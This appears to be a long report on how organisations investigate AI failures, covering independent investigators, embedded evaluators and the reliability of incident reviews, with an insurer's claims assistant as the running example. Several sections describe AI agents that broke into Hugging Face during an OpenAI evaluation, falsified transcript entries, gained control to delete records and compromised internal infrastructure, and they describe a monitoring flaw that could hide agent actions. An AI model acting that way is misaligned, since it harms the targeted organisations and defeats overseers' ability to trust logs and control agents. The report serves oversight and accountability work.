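They agree to run the assistant on 1,200 new claims, chosen at random from this week's work, with the instruction removed and the files in place. If the repair has had no effect and the recommendation rate is still 0.25%, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one recommendation. Two clerks from different teams will each read every summary. Before they start, everyone agrees on what counts as a recommendation, including softer wording. At 90 seconds a summary, each clerk needs 30 hours,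 so the deadline is five working days away. Until then, clerks will keep checking every live summary, which costs €30,000 a week.

They also write down what each result will mean:

| | No recommendations | One or more |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed meaning | The files may stay for now | The files must go too |
| How the assistant runs | A keyword filter replaces full checking; clerks read 1,000 summaries a week as a check on the filter | Full checking continues until another 1,200 fresh claims, without the files, come out clean |
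| Chance of this result if the repair does nothing | 5% | 95% |
| Chance if the repair works as well on fresh claims as on the ten | 89% | 11% |

The last row assumes that the 25-fold drop on the ten claims applies to all claims. The rate would then be 0.01%, or about four recommendations a week.

Suppose the clerks find none. This result is about 18 times as likely if the repair works that well as if it does nothing, so the chief risk officer lets the files stay and moves to the filter. The researcher attaches a dissent, pointing out that if the repair had only halved the rate, leaving 50 recommendations a week, the clerks would still find none more than a fifth of the time. The researcher predicts that the weekly search of all 40,000 summaries will find more than ten. The chief risk officer agrees that if it does, full checking will resume the same day without another argument.

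If the clerks find one such recommendation, the manager can fairly say that even a good repair would produce this result about one time in nine. But the manager accepted that risk before the test was run, and a single recommendation is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about one to more than 180 a week. The chief risk officer orders the files removed, and the manager's dissent is recorded with an estimate of the extra time handlers will need without them. The manager may appeal to the chief executive and then to the board's risk committee, but the files stay out in the meantime.

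Neither result shows whether Monday's update contributed, so the insurer still needs the vendor's test of the old version. The results also don't determine who should pay for full checking, which will cost €90,000 if it lasts three weeks. If the contract required 30 days' notice of the update and the vendor gave none, the insurer has a good argument that the vendor broke the agreement. To recover the money, it would probably also have to show that proper notice would have let it avoid the cost. Arbitration fees could amount to much of the €90,000, so the two companies would do better to ask a single expert whether the update contributed and negotiate payment once they have the answer.

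## Bringing in outside investigators

The insurer's dispute procedure depends on someone inside the company making a finding that the others will accept. Suppose the review lead discovers that the chief risk officer personally approved the instruction to flag anything unusual, after the researcher had warned against it. The review lead works for the chief risk officer, and the general counsel, who would close the case as deputy, approved the launch. Even an accurate finding from either of them would persuade few claimants. The insurer now needs an outside investigator, a person or body from outside both the organisation and its vendors, to establish what happened.

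An organisation should bring in outside investigators when one party holds the decisive records and the others don't trust its account of them, as with Fujitsu and the subpostmasters, or when nobody on the staff can interpret the evidence. Harm to people who have no part in the review is another good reason. The number of faulty outputs matters less. If 10,000 letters carry the wrong date, the organisation may only need to have a programmer fix the error and to apologise to the recipients.

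Outside investigators may cost more than the fault did. They also start late and need time to learn how the system works, so the insurer can't wait for them to arrive before pausing the system and copying the records.

### The terms that decide independence

| Term | The organisation keeps control | The investigator has control |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It picks the investigator and approves each team member | A regulator, a board committee or both sides of the dispute make the choice |
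| Payment | It pays a fee that it can renew or withhold | A third party holds a fee fixed in advance, or the public pays |
| Scope | It sets the questions and the dates | The investigator can follow evidence beyond the first questions |
| Access | It selects the records and the staff | The investigator searches the records and approaches staff directly |
| Redaction | It removes whatever it likes | It removes only listed kinds of secret, and the investigator says what each cut does to the conclusions |
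| Publication | It decides whether and when | The investigator publishes by an agreed date |

A good term in an outside investigator's agreement doesn't make up for a bad one. An investigator who takes no fee but sees only selected files still depends on whoever selected them. One who sees everything but can't publish may help the organisation a great deal but do very little for its customers.

An organisation has fair reasons to keep some control over what an outside investigator publishes. A report on an insurer's AI system, for example, can expose claimants' medical details or an unfixed security hole. The insurer can prevent this by listing in advance the kinds of information the investigator may not publish, but it should not be able to remove passages because they are embarrassing.

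### How air accident investigators use the companies involved

When an aircraft crashes, the people who know most about it usually work for the companies that built it or flew it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, uses their knowledge through what it calls the party system:

1. The NTSB puts one of its own staff in charge and sets up groups for subjects such as engines or flight operations, each under an NTSB specialist.
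2. It names the parties to the investigation, usually the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. By law, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, is a party to every aviation case.
3. The parties send technical staff, who help to collect and check the facts. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives.
4. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties, though each party may submit its own proposed findings.
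5. The five members of the board vote on the probable cause and on recommendations.

The board can subpoena records, but it doesn't decide who is liable. US law keeps the board's reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its staff's factual reports. An insurer could set up much of this by contract. The vendor's engineer and the claims manager would help the investigator gather records and would check the factual chapters for mistakes, but they would leave before anyone discussed the cause.

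Critics of the system argue that the parties can shape an analysis they don't write. They know which tests are possible and which old documents exist, and they learn early what may be useful in court. The research organisation RAND concluded in *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study for the NTSB, that parties facing lawsuits had conflicts of interest that could threaten an investigation's integrity. It recommended that the NTSB bring in more experts from universities and government laboratories. The investigation of a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996 supports the criticism. Three years after the explosion, the NTSB learned that Boeing had studied fuel-tank heat in a military version of the aircraft in 1980. Boeing blamed poor communication between its military and civilian divisions.

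The usual reply is that the NTSB, with about 400 staff, could never employ enough specialists in every aircraft, and that the parties watch one another. If an airline's engineers blame a valve, the manufacturer's engineers will ask about maintenance. The NTSB can also punish a party. Boeing gave reporters unreleased information about the investigation into a door panel that blew off a 737 MAX 9, and in June 2024 the board responded by cutting off the company's access to the material investigators were producing.

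I find the reply convincing where the parties really do have opposing interests.

At an AI laboratory, one company may have built the model, run it and kept the logs, so there is often no other party with records to check against its own. If the Hugging Face attack had been investigated the way the NTSB investigates accidents, the inquiry would have included Hugging Face's engineers, who had their own records and good reason to question OpenAI's.

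### The inquiry at OpenAI

After that attack, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe their terms and methods in enough detail for others to judge them.

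| Term | What applied |
|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI invited the three investigators |
| Payment | No fee, but free credits for running OpenAI's models, of which they used about $400,000 |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Access | Six days in OpenAI's offices, with records that OpenAI supplied and in-depth conversations with nine of its researchers |
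| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Publication | The investigators published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI added the last one. The other six resembled questions that METR had published as a model for such inquiries. Three more from METR's model were deferred: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its repairs were also out of scope.

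The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model afterwards, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most useful kind of test, which is to replay the case from one point in the transcript and count how often the model attacks. Anthropic could do this for its Mythos 5 case, but these investigators had only the record of the original attack.

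That record was also too long to read in full, since a single transcript could run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. So the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, search the transcripts and summarise what they found. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summarising agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators said they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They checked samples by hand but had to trust much of the rest.

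### How much of the record the investigators had

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators needed to find out how much the search had missed. They could compare the transcripts with a copy of the message board the agents had used. If the transcripts were complete, they should have included every agent that posted there.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent look for who wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The agent found the writers of only three of those 15 in the roughly 285 transcripts then available.

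Three out of 15 is 20%, but with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. If the transcripts had contained half of the attack messages, the chance of tracing three or fewer would have been about 2%. If they had contained 30%, the chance would have been about 30%, so a true share of 30% fits the result well. The sample shows that most of the relevant activity was probably missing from the transcripts, but it was far too small to estimate how much.

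There was a further source of error, because an author could be in the transcripts without the agent finding it. OpenAI later searched more closely for the same 15 messages and traced six. It also ran a larger check:

| Check | Messages | Traced | Share | 95% interval from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators' first search | 15 about the attack | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
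| OpenAI's larger check | About 300 about the attack | About 75 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Check of the enlarged set | 100 on any subject | 99 | 99% | 95% to almost 100% |

A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct for authors the search overlooked. OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30%, slightly above the 25% it had traced. If its larger search had overlooked half the authors present, as the investigators' first search apparently did, coverage would have been nearer 50%. Either way, the investigators were missing at least half of the activity they had come to study.

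The investigators had proposed a broader collection of records on 3 August, but OpenAI said that assembling it would take too long. After the larger check, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. OpenAI selected every transcript that mentioned the message board's address and gave the investigators enough information to check the result. They then traced 93 of 100 new messages to the exact action that created them and another six to a likely author.

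Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the enlarged set wrote well over 95% of the messages in the period. That is slightly more confident than the check's result of 99 out of 100 can justify on its own. They put the share of activity captured lower, at a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps. The check also couldn't detect messages missing from OpenAI's copy of the board. By the time OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete entries, although the investigators found no sign that they had deleted any.

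The additional transcripts changed the findings. In the larger set, the investigators found at least 96 transcripts with entries that agents had falsified, mostly in small experiments. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have reported on a minority of the evidence without knowing that some of it was false.

The insurer can run the same check on its vendor by drawing 100 of its own stored summaries at random and asking for the technical record that matches each request number. If all 100 arrive, then by the rule of three probably no more than about 3% are missing overall. A vendor that withheld only the embarrassing records would probably still pass, so the insurer should also ask for the records of every summary it knows to be faulty.

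### What critics and the investigators said

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened. He said the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. Much of the compromise happened after 13 July. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the argument that trade secrets prevent wider access, since inspectors already examine aircraft and nuclear systems whose makers also have secrets.

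The investigators also had reservations. Cotra said that their view of the incident had changed substantially over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR needs good relations with companies and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without these considerations.

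OpenAI could redact the public version of the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that they could not describe, and they wrote that it had not.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support later inquiries. OpenAI twice extended the visit after the investigators documented gaps, though it had no obligation to do so. But the critics are right about the inquiry's scope. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for what happened in the weeks outside the inquiry and whether the repairs worked, and the investigators neither saw that report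 in advance nor checked it.

### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

An investigator who arrives after an incident spends the first days learning where the records are, which an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for weeks or months, could already know. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators broad access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company.

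Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in October. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's staff get office space, equipment and access to internal systems, and Anthropic's employees are expected to share information with them. The exceptions include model architectures, because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read, METR might see the effect without being able to study the cause. In August, Anthropic had collected material for METR on break-ins by its models, but it is unclear whether METR has published findings on them.

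OpenAI had tried embedding evaluators before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. They found, among other things, a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

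OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators could tell readers about important cuts, but in this pilot they couldn't disclose redactions independently. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, and the evaluators said they hadn't verified this. The exercise clearly helped OpenAI, but outsiders learned much less about whether the monitoring now works.

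On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study awaits agreement |
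| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examining models' inner workings during training to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms are the most informative of the four. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a better rule than the one in the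 summer pilot, because readers can find out that OpenAI refused.

Critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of a team. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. This would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about a manager. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

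OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. It is reasonable for OpenAI to want to protect its designs, because an assessor could later work for a competitor. But that risk is a much better reason for confidentiality agreements and supervised devices than for letting OpenAI choose which employees assessors interview.

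In October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. The three dispute this, and outsiders haven't seen the evidence. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, so an organisation that invites an investigator should tell its staff in writing what they may discuss, and promise not to punish anyone who keeps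 to that.

### Evaluators with other business at the laboratory

An outside assessor's other interests can complicate its work, as Goodfire's position shows. The blogger thezvi says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Thezvi thinks the new arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire will help to debug models as well as assess them, so it could end up assessing its own fixes.

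Such firms are worth using because few people can do this work, and those who help build or repair models learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. Refusing a large offer is also some evidence of independence. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. The simplest answer is to accept the engineering help without counting it as an independent assessment, and to have a different firm check the repairs.

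Avoiding fees doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, as METR's footnote about its relations with companies shows. The evaluator still depends on a laboratory that can decline to invite it back.

A field experiment in Gujarat, in western India, gives the best evidence of how much this kind of dependence can distort findings. The state required certain polluting factories to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years and reported the results in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013. They randomly split 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of their measurements.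 In the second year they also paid these auditors according to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The factories also reduced their pollution in response, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

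The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It may also be a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI, because an engineer can measure a chimney again the next week, but nobody could rerun OpenAI's main model. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified investigators, which AI doesn't have yet. The result is still good evidence against relying on professional pride alone to keep auditors honest.

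The insurer can adopt parts of the Gujarat system without running an experiment. The board's risk committee, rather than the chief risk officer, could choose an investigator from a list that the claims department and the vendor have both accepted. It could pay the whole fee into a lawyer's account at the start, so that nobody can withhold it over an unwelcome finding. At an invented rate of €1,500 a day, ten days would cost €15,000, half the cost of one week's full checking. The contract should let the investigator request more time in writing and tell the board if the company refuses. It should also bar the investigator from selling the insurer any repair work for a year.

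### Proposals for a public investigator

All these arrangements depend on the organisation's consent. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments, is voluntary. A lawsuit can proceed without that consent, and California's case against OpenAI, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, may bring out records that no assessor has seen. But each side in a lawsuit looks for evidence that helps it win.

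The United States briefly had something closer to an NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 it found that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed hackers to read US officials' email. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were examining intrusions into American telephone networks.

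Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would address some of these weaknesses by creating a federal board. The president would appoint five members and the Senate would confirm them, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it would have no regulatory power, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

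Subpoena power would remove the problem the investigators faced at OpenAI, where the company decided which records to supply and when. A board could also set its own dates and call engineers from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. It would still need people able to analyse millions of pages of transcripts, and might have to borrow analysts from the companies, as the NTSB does. Presidential appointment is also a risk, since a president who dislikes an inquiry could leave seats empty.

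The bill Markey introduced is still a proposal, as are the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Indian Express describes those two acts as creating a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, particularly those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify, depending on how the board interpreted "major". The board would not investigate a claims assistant that wrongly recommended refusing claims, because that involves no security breach.

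## Checking whether the reviews can be trusted

No public board is likely to examine the insurer's claims assistant, so the insurer has to check for itself whether its reviews are reliable. It can't tell from the paperwork, because a review that blames the wrong cause produces the same forms, signatures and closing date as one that finds the right one.

An outsider can test whether a review process is reliable. In a reliable process, two competent reviewers working separately from the same records reach similar findings, and they judge a decision the same way however much harm followed. Staff disclose what they know even when it is awkward, and the remedies stop the fault from returning. Hospitals have reviewed their own failures for decades, and researchers have found weaknesses in those reviews in all four respects.

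### Reviewers who disagree

In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* in the medical journal JAMA. Doctors had read the records of 111 patients who died in seven US veterans' hospitals and judged whether better care would have prevented each death. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, they thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But the doctors often disagreed about which deaths were preventable.

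*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the 383 reviews and put the reliability of a single review at 0.23, so only 23% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the deaths. Another 17% came from some doctors being harsher than others, and the remaining 60% was inconsistency that neither explained. Reliability was only slightly higher, at 0.27, among British doctors who reviewed a different set of deaths.

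Averaging several independent reviews cancels out some of the inconsistency. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* reviews:

*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solving for the number of reviews gives

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *R*))

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use a target reliability of 0.8 for a decision about a single death. If one review has a reliability (*r*) of 0.23, the formula gives (0.8 × 0.77) ÷ (0.23 × 0.2), or 13.4, so reaching the target takes 14 reviewers. The researchers round *r* to 0.25 and get 12.

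| Independent reviews of the same case | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.81 |

Few organisations will pay 14 people to review one case, but they can rely less on questions that need this kind of judgement. In the hospital study *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers reached good agreement on whether a patient had suffered an adverse event, but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable. Similarly, the insurer's reviewers should find it easier to agree on whether the assistant retrieved an old file containing "refuse" than on whether the claims department should have foreseen the result.

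Committee discussion is a poor substitute for separate reviews. Hofer and colleagues reported in 2000 that discussion between reviewers did not improve the reliability of their ratings of hospital care. Two reviewers who discuss a case may agree with each other, while another pair may discuss the same case equally well and reach the opposite conclusion.

The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) published an expert's suspicion that many of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that medical error was rarer than people claimed. This may be unfair, since they did their reviews in the late 1990s and the national report that made the issue famous came out only at the end of 1999. The general objection is still sound, and it means that 14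 runs of one language model would not count as 14 reviewers, because they would tend to miss the same things.

For a serious case, the insurer should have two people write their findings separately before they talk, and bring in a third if the findings differ. It can also borrow methods from *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, in which 67 experienced doctors received a day's training, written guidance and a structured form, and went only to hospitals with which they had no previous connection. An auditor assessing the overall quality of the reviews needs fewer readers per case, because some errors cancel out across cases.

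### How the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers usually know how a case ended, and this affects how they judge decisions made before the outcome was known. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 anaesthesiologists and 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions between two groups of reviewers, who didn't know the study's purpose.

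The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

A reviewer could defend some of this shift by arguing that a terrible result may be a sign of carelessness that nobody recorded. But the same reasoning would let an investigator fault any decision that turned out badly, without identifying anything the person did wrong.

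Later experiments found the same tendency, though not always as strongly. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three invented hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 3.25 if the patient died and 2.99 if the patient came to little or no harm. They also chose punitive recommendations more often after a death. Their ratings of whether the incident was avoidable barely changed. Patient-safety experts showed some bias, but less than other participants. The researchers recruited everyone through social media, so the exact figures may not apply to working investigators.

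In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked diagnostic decisions out of 10. They gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 for the same decisions when the patient did badly. A mark of 5 or less meant the trainee's performance was insufficient.

The insurer can hide the outcome from a reviewer whose only task is to judge an earlier decision, such as the duty manager's choice to hold the summaries or the chief risk officer's approval of an instruction. Somebody else prepares a file that stops at the moment of the decision, and the reviewer writes down a verdict before seeing what happened next. The insurer should also mix in decisions from ordinary days, because reviewers may otherwise assume that something went wrong in any case they are sent.

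Other reviewers need to know the outcome. The review lead needs it to trace wrongly refused claimants, and anyone rating severity or choosing compensation needs to know what harm was done. The outcome also can't be hidden in a small office or after a famous case. Everyone who now criticises OpenAI's decision of 27 June to let its hacking evaluation continue knows that agents later broke into Hugging Face. A fairer test would be to show security staff elsewhere that day's alert, with identifying details removed, along with alerts from evaluations that ended harmlessly. If most of them would have stopped OpenAI's run, the criticism would be much stronger.

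### Reviews without personal blame

A clerk who refused a claim because the assistant recommended it may be the only person who knows this happened. If the clerk expects a reprimand, the insurer may never find out. Many software companies therefore run "blameless" reviews, in which they describe what each person knew and why an action made sense at the time, then look for the conditions that made a mistake likely. A blameless review of the clerk's case would record that the unauthorised recommendation looked like part of the summary and that the clerk was reading the 300th summary of the day, rather than that the clerk failed to notice it.

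US aviation offers staff a more formal version. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Critics object that reviews without blame let managers escape responsibility. If the head of claims cut the time for checking summaries to save money, a report about "workload pressures" could hide that decision and who made it. People can also avoid responsibility by blaming the AI model. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a model has no career or professional standing to lose, so the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it. He argues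 that saying the agents in the Hugging Face attack "went rogue" misplaces accountability, since people had set the task, reduced the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed.

The usual reply is to separate honest error from recklessness, which safety specialists call "just culture". A clerk who overlooks a sentence has made an honest error, and punishment won't make the next clerk more attentive. An engineer who skips a test because the whole team skips it has taken a risk without properly recognising it. That engineer needs coaching, and a manager who asks why the team skips the test. A manager who knows that the assistant is recommending refusals and hides this from the review lead is reckless and should face discipline. One practical test is whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same.

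This reply is good in principle, but somebody has to decide which category applies, and outcome bias can affect that decision too. A clerk's oversight may look reckless if a claimant lost a house because of it. Seniority can have the opposite effect, as when an organisation calls a director's gamble a "strategic judgement". To limit both problems, the insurer can have someone other than the review lead decide on discipline, using a file that leaves out the outcome, and can apply the same test to managers' decisions about budgets and staffing. The finding should also state who approved each important decision, because a review can record responsibility without recommending punishment.

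### Legal protection for people who report

California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier AI developers since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

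Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered, though California's general whistleblower law may help others. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. This could matter in a dispute like the one over the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

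The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They may report internally or go straight to an authority, and in narrower circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they may go public. Organisations with at least 50 workers must normally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employer that penalises someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

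The directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and an unexpected output may not breach any of them. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so ignoring them isn't yet a breach that someone could report. The directive might still protect a clerk at the insurer, because it also covers EU rules on insurance and personal data, but the clerk can't be expected to work this out before speaking up. The insurer should promise the same protection to anyone who honestly reports unexpected output.

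### Whether reviews improve anything

An after-action review is a structured discussion in which people who have just done a task compare what they intended with what happened. Armies developed the method for training. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, published in Human Factors, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that such reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an improvement of 0.79 in a 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies, published in the Journal of Applied Psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, the average review participant would outperform roughly three-quarters of non-participants.

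These effects are large, but many of the studies took place in training or simulations, where the same people soon repeat a similar task and someone can score it. The insurer's review lead, by contrast, investigates a rare fault and passes the remedies to other people, who may carry them out months later.

Root cause analysis in hospitals is more like the insurer's reviews, and its record is less encouraging. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. Of the contributing factors, 47% concerned the people involved. The researchers rated 43% of the recommendations as weak and 51% as medium, which leaves about 6% as strong. They found no contributing factors in 23% of the investigations.

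A review's recommendation is weak if it relies on people changing their behaviour, usually after training or a reminder, and strong if it changes the equipment or process so that they don't have to remember. At the insurer, an email telling clerks to watch for recommendations in the AI's output would be a weak measure, and software that removes them before clerks see the output would be a strong one.

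Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, also found that few recommendations were strong: fewer than 7% of 4,579, taken from ten earlier studies. These ratings predict how well a type of remedy should work and don't measure what it achieved. None of the studies they reviewed described a specific method for turning findings into recommendations. The review also found little evidence that the investigations made care safer, partly because few researchers had checked.

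The evidence that remedies go unfinished is based more on opinion. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a survey of health staff in Australia and other countries, the vast majority disagreed that hospitals reliably carry out recommendations. A participant in *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* described "a revolving wheel" of reviews in which the same events kept coming back. People may remember the failures better than the repairs, but an organisation can easily check by counting how many recommendations were carried out.

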